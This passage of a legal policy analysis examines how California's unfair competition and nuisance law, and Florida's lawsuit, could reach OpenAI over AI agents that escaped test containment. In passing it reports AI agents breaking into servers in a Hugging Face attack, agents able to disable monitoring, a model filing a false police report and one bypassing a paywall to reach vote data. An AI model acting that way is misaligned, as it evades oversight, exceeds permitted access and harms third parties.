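The UCL forbids fraudulent, unlawful and unfair business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three.

A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that a customer relied on a statement and lost money. This is probably the state's simplest claim, because a judge can compare what OpenAI told the public about its controls with what its staff knew at the time. OpenAI could answer that its statements were true when it made them, or that they were too general to mislead anyone. For example, a promise of strong safeguards is much harder to disprove than a promise to check every log within a day.

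To prove an unlawful practice, the state would need to show that OpenAI broke some other law. If the state relied on a law against unauthorized access to computers, OpenAI could argue that such laws target people who break in knowingly, and that nobody at the company told its agents to do so. California's statute barring defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy would help the state, but it would not prove that OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

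"Unfair" is the broadest category, and California courts have not settled on a single test for it. One common test weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness. OpenAI could correctly say that testing models for dangerous abilities protects the public. It could also argue that developers would test less if a failed test led to a lawsuit. The state would reply that it objects to the weak containment, not the testing.

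To prove a public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeal court upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The case helps Bonta because it concerned a known danger that companies had spread widely. But the paint was already on the walls of those homes, whereas OpenAI's agents have not harmed most internet users.

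OpenAI can therefore argue that the state is treating a risk as a nuisance. It can also argue that it has fixed the problem, which would leave little for a court to stop. The state will point to later incidents and to OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. To accept this claim, the court would have to go further beyond precedent than for any other claim in the case.

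Free speech defenses will probably matter less here than in suits over chatbots. In one chatbot suit, OpenAI has raised the First Amendment against a widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the shooting that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Breaking into a server is not speech, and the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. The argument over OpenAI's safety statements, which are speech, would therefore be about whether they were misleading and commercial.

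### How $2,500 adds up

The UCL penalty per violation is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum. OpenAI's potential liability depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations, as White Castle's did in the case over its fingerprint scans. The table applies the full penalty to one defendant, and its third row is hypothetical.

| What the court counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
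| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading safety statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The state would have to prove more than 100,000 violations for penalties to exceed the $250 million needed to deter the $50 million violation in the earlier example. This is possible in a deception case. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, at $1,250 per violation. It is harder to see how a few dozen escapes from a test environment could amount to 100,000 violations.

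The injunction may matter more than the money. A court could order OpenAI to isolate its tests, monitor them continuously and prove that it was doing so, and might appoint an outsider to check. The $17 billion settlement with Meta over harm to children, which Bonta and other attorneys general announced in August 2026, includes an independent auditor to oversee compliance. General law could therefore give California something close to the compulsory audits that its legislature removed from SB 53, though only for companies it has sued.

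### Wider reach and poorer notice

General law also covers companies and conduct that SB 53 leaves out.

| | SB 53 | UCL | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue? | Attorney general, for penalties | Attorney general, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers, and private parties who have lost money or property | Public officials, and private parties with a special injury |
| Which companies can it penalize or restrain? | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Any business | Anyone |
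| What must the plaintiff show? | One of four listed violations | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | A substantial, unreasonable interference with the public |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, for public officials only | None |
| Can a court order changes? | Not under the act | Yes | Yes |

Larkfield, the invented developer, has $300 million in revenue, so it cannot owe a penalty under SB 53. But if its website told customers that engineers read the agents' logs every day, that statement would have been false during the three weeks when nobody did, and the attorney general could sue under the UCL. If Larkfield had $800 million in revenue, failing to follow its framework would violate SB 53 and also count as an unlawful practice under the UCL, so a judge could order it to resume the daily log reviews.

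The California Supreme Court held in Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999) that another law blocks a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law only if it bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. That largely answers an objection a company might raise, that courts should not add to the few duties the legislature chose when it considered frontier AI. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from writing a framework, but that exemption does not permit them to mislead customers.

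SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements is a closer case, because the UCL's ban on deceptive practices has no such exception. When Larkfield's chief executive wrongly assured a reporter that engineers were reading the logs, she may have been protected under SB 53 but open to a lawsuit under the UCL. Larkfield could argue that the exception clearly permits such statements, and the state could respond that it only keeps them from violating SB 53. If the state is right, the exception, a compromise that developers won in the legislature, protects them from SB 53's larger penalty but not from a UCL lawsuit.

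Because general law is so broad, it gives companies less warning of what it requires. SB 53 specifies which topics a developer must cover, when it must publish and how many days it has to report an incident. A compliance officer can turn those requirements into a checklist, but not a standard like "unfair". Similarly, a developer planning a dangerous test cannot look up how much isolation a judge will later consider reasonable. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025) quotes Bonta as saying of chatbot safety, "We leave it to them for the how." This lets companies choose their methods, but they find out only afterward whether they chose well.

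The lack of notice is a smaller problem for the deception claim. A developer doesn't need detailed rules to know that it shouldn't promise constant oversight and then fail to provide it. Bonta also issued two advisories in 2025 reminding companies that existing law applied to AI. Anthropic's 2024 warning about officials with unsettled theories of safety applies much better to the nuisance and unfairness claims, where the court must judge the precautions themselves.

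Prosecutors also get some of their evidence from developers' own public statements. California uses nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the company could foresee this one. Warning the public is usually responsible, and a company should not be better off in court for staying silent. But lawyers may conclude that silence is safer and advise executives to say less.

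Attorneys general also have powers that depend on a company's history. OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured. After a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, California's attorney general obtained concessions on the use of charitable assets, on giving priority to safety, and on staying in California, all without using a frontier AI statute (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Google and Meta did not start as charities, so this power gives the state no similar hold over them.

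### Advocacy groups and the UCL

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, the advocacy groups Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI filed their own UCL case in the same court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants and asks for court orders but no money.

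The groups describe losses of control at more than one developer. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they cite a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police and a model that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. They also quote the companies' leaders on the danger of their own products, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. From this they argue that the companies know they cannot control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

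The groups' first obstacle is standing, the right to bring the case. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. That year California voters approved Proposition 64, which restricted private suits to people and organizations that have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the challenged practice. Public officials don't have to meet this test.

The loss can be small, and for an organization it can be the cost of responding to the practice. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association proceed because it had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy that threatened its mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. An AI safety group could point to staff time it spent helping families or institutions deal with the companies' conduct. The companies would presumably answer that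 these groups campaign about AI anyway and would have spent the money even without a violation. That argument could be a serious problem for a group founded to warn about AI, but less of a problem for one that had to take staff off other work.

A private plaintiff who gets past this stage may be able to rely on SB 53, even though the act gives private parties no right to sue. The leading case is Rose v. Bank of America (2013). Customers said the bank had not given them account disclosures required by a federal statute. Congress had repealed that statute's private right of action, but the California Supreme Court let the customers sue under the UCL. It reasoned that they were enforcing California's ban on unlawful practices and borrowing the federal statute only to show that the bank's conduct was unlawful. The court also found that Congress had left room for such state laws.

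The same reasoning would let a business that lost money through an SB 53 violation ask for an injunction. Suppose a hospital paid Larkfield for a service after reading a false statement in Larkfield's safety framework, and could show that it would not otherwise have paid. The hospital could not collect SB 53's penalty, but it might get its money back and an order requiring Larkfield to correct the framework.

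SB 53 says that only the attorney general may bring an action for its penalties. The clause still seems to allow private suits under the UCL, since it concerns penalties and private plaintiffs can't obtain those under the UCL either. A developer could argue that the legislature meant to bar private suits altogether, and Rose recognizes that a statute can do this. But SB 53's enforcement clause has no language like that in California's Consumer Privacy Act, which forbids anyone to use a violation of most of its provisions as the basis for a private suit under another law.

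California's 58 district attorneys can each sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) without the attorney general's permission, which also makes it hard to keep enforcement narrow. A drafter who wants a single enforcer needs to say so for other laws as well as the new one. Even a clause that bars UCL suits based on violations of the AI statute would leave deception claims in place, because those claims don't require such a violation.

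Supporters of narrow enforcement could fairly argue that if fraud and nuisance law can already be used against a reckless developer, the AI statute can keep to a short list of duties without leaving the public defenseless. But relying on general law gives up what made narrow enforcement attractive to developers, the promise that the state would not act against them until a disaster had happened or was close.

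### Florida's request to halt development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before California went to court. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, four times California's, and Uthmeier also wants Altman to pay personally.

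The suit was originally about ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction and added the Hugging Face attack and other losses of control to his case. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion relies on a news story about tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

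Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The conservative outlet The Blaze lists more restrictions in *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). Under the order, OpenAI could not call ChatGPT safe, accurate or reliable, and the chatbot could not use human-like language that presents it as a trusted friend or offer more information after answering a question. The Blaze says the sanction for disobeying would be a ban on releasing new models in Florida, which is much narrower than a ban on developing them.

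OpenAI can withhold a product from one state, but it can't limit a halt in model development to Florida. An order against development would therefore bind the company's engineers in San Francisco and affect its customers worldwide. The order would also amount to requiring advance approval, which California's legislature has never done. OpenAI told Walker and Lotz that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

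The case had meanwhile moved to federal court, but in September a federal judge returned it to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge found that the federal court had no jurisdiction over consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law. Florida alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke a federal law on children's privacy, so it is borrowing a statute much as the customers in Rose did.

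The judge also held that "complete preemption" does not apply. That doctrine covers the few fields where federal law is so dominant that courts treat a state claim as a federal one. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI could still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims.

The Associated Press reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot before California did. They accuse the company of harming children and giving adults dangerous medical advice, among other things. Most of these allegations concern injuries to individual users, so even a national law on catastrophic risk might not affect them.

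### Elected prosecutors and national policy

Uthmeier's motion illustrates the worry that, under general law, an official elected by one state can try to set policy for the whole country. Governor Ron DeSantis appointed him, and he was running to keep the job in November's election, according to WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026). He announced the motion in a video about five weeks before the vote, telling OpenAI to "stop calling it safe". An attorney general seeking election gains attention from a bold request whether or not a judge grants it. If the request succeeded, users and companies in the other 49 states would bear part of the burden without having had a say.

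Settlements give attorneys general even more influence, with less supervision. In the Meta case, they negotiated default daily time limits for young users, a block on overnight use that only parents can lift, and better age checks. Legislators might have chosen the same rules, but they would have debated them in public. A state can refuse to join such a settlement, as Florida and New Mexico did, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

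Politics does not fully explain Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI. He sued 13 days after the November election, too late to win votes in it, and California's finances gave him reason to hold back. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI investment had helped turn the state's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus, and that about half of the $366 billion in venture capital the industry brought to the state in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. An attorney general whose state depends on a few developers might be too lenient with them, while one whose state has no large AI companies can attack them with little harm to local employers.

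Bonta's office will also need the expertise to say what safe testing requires. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes the office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires will help decide which orders the state requests, but a judge must approve any that OpenAI does not agree to. That check is weaker if the judge knows even less about AI than the state's lawyers.

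The usual reply to this worry is that nobody else is acting. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and an attorney general who waits for one may leave residents exposed to a danger that the companies themselves describe as grave. On 24 September, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general urged Congress to create mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, with government investigators who could examine companies' books and records. Bonta said only federal action could achieve the national and international coordination needed to prevent catastrophic harm.

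The coalition also asked Congress to preserve stricter state laws and to let state officials enforce the new federal law. So its members accept that states are a poor substitute for a national regulator, but want to keep their own powers once one exists.

Congress's inaction is a good reason for states to pursue fraud and stop dangers that cross their borders, but a weaker reason for one judge to decide, at one state's request, when a company may train its next model. The scope of an order should depend on what the state has proved. If California proves that OpenAI ran tests it could not contain, a court can order better containment without taking over the rest of the company's research.

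### Executive Order 14365 and what Congress would have to displace

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. According to Hindustan Times, it declared that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and directed the administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also put at risk some federal grants to states with such laws. Trump's advisers were to draft a bill that would override conflicting state AI laws but spare those on certain subjects, including child safety.

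An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no general federal AI statute. The order was aimed at AI laws, and Bonta's case does not depend on one. The UCL is even harder to challenge than SB 53 because it applies equally to businesses in every industry.

Congress could do what the president can't. To make narrow enforcement truly exclusive for catastrophic risk, it would have to displace at least the following:

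- State frontier AI laws, such as SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.
- State consumer protection statutes, including the UCL, as they apply to developers' safety practices and safety claims.
- Public nuisance, negligence and product liability claims over the same risks.
- The Federal Trade Commission's existing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, since federal general law overlaps with the new statute too.

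The draft Great American AI Act would suspend, for three years, state regulation of how AI systems are built. Its effect on Bonta's case would depend on whether courts treated the UCL as that kind of regulation. If Congress exempted laws that apply to all businesses, California could no longer enforce SB 53 but could still sue developers under the UCL, which is vaguer and less predictable.

Displacing all four would give developers the certainty they want, but it would leave a serious gap in enforcement. A company could lie to customers by saying it kept its agents under constant watch, and face no penalty until the agents caused a catastrophe or were about to. Even in 2024, Anthropic did not ask for that. It wanted the state to be able to act early against materially false statements about a safety protocol.

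Congress could more defensibly reserve to a federal authority any order that stops or restricts a model's development, and leave states free to punish deception and compensate injured people. That would remove the most far-reaching part of Florida's motion while leaving California's deception claim largely intact. California's request for safer testing would be harder to classify, because an order to isolate a test also restricts development. Congress would have to give the federal authority the power and staff to issue such orders. Otherwise, nobody could deal with an emergency that Bonta could now take to a judge.
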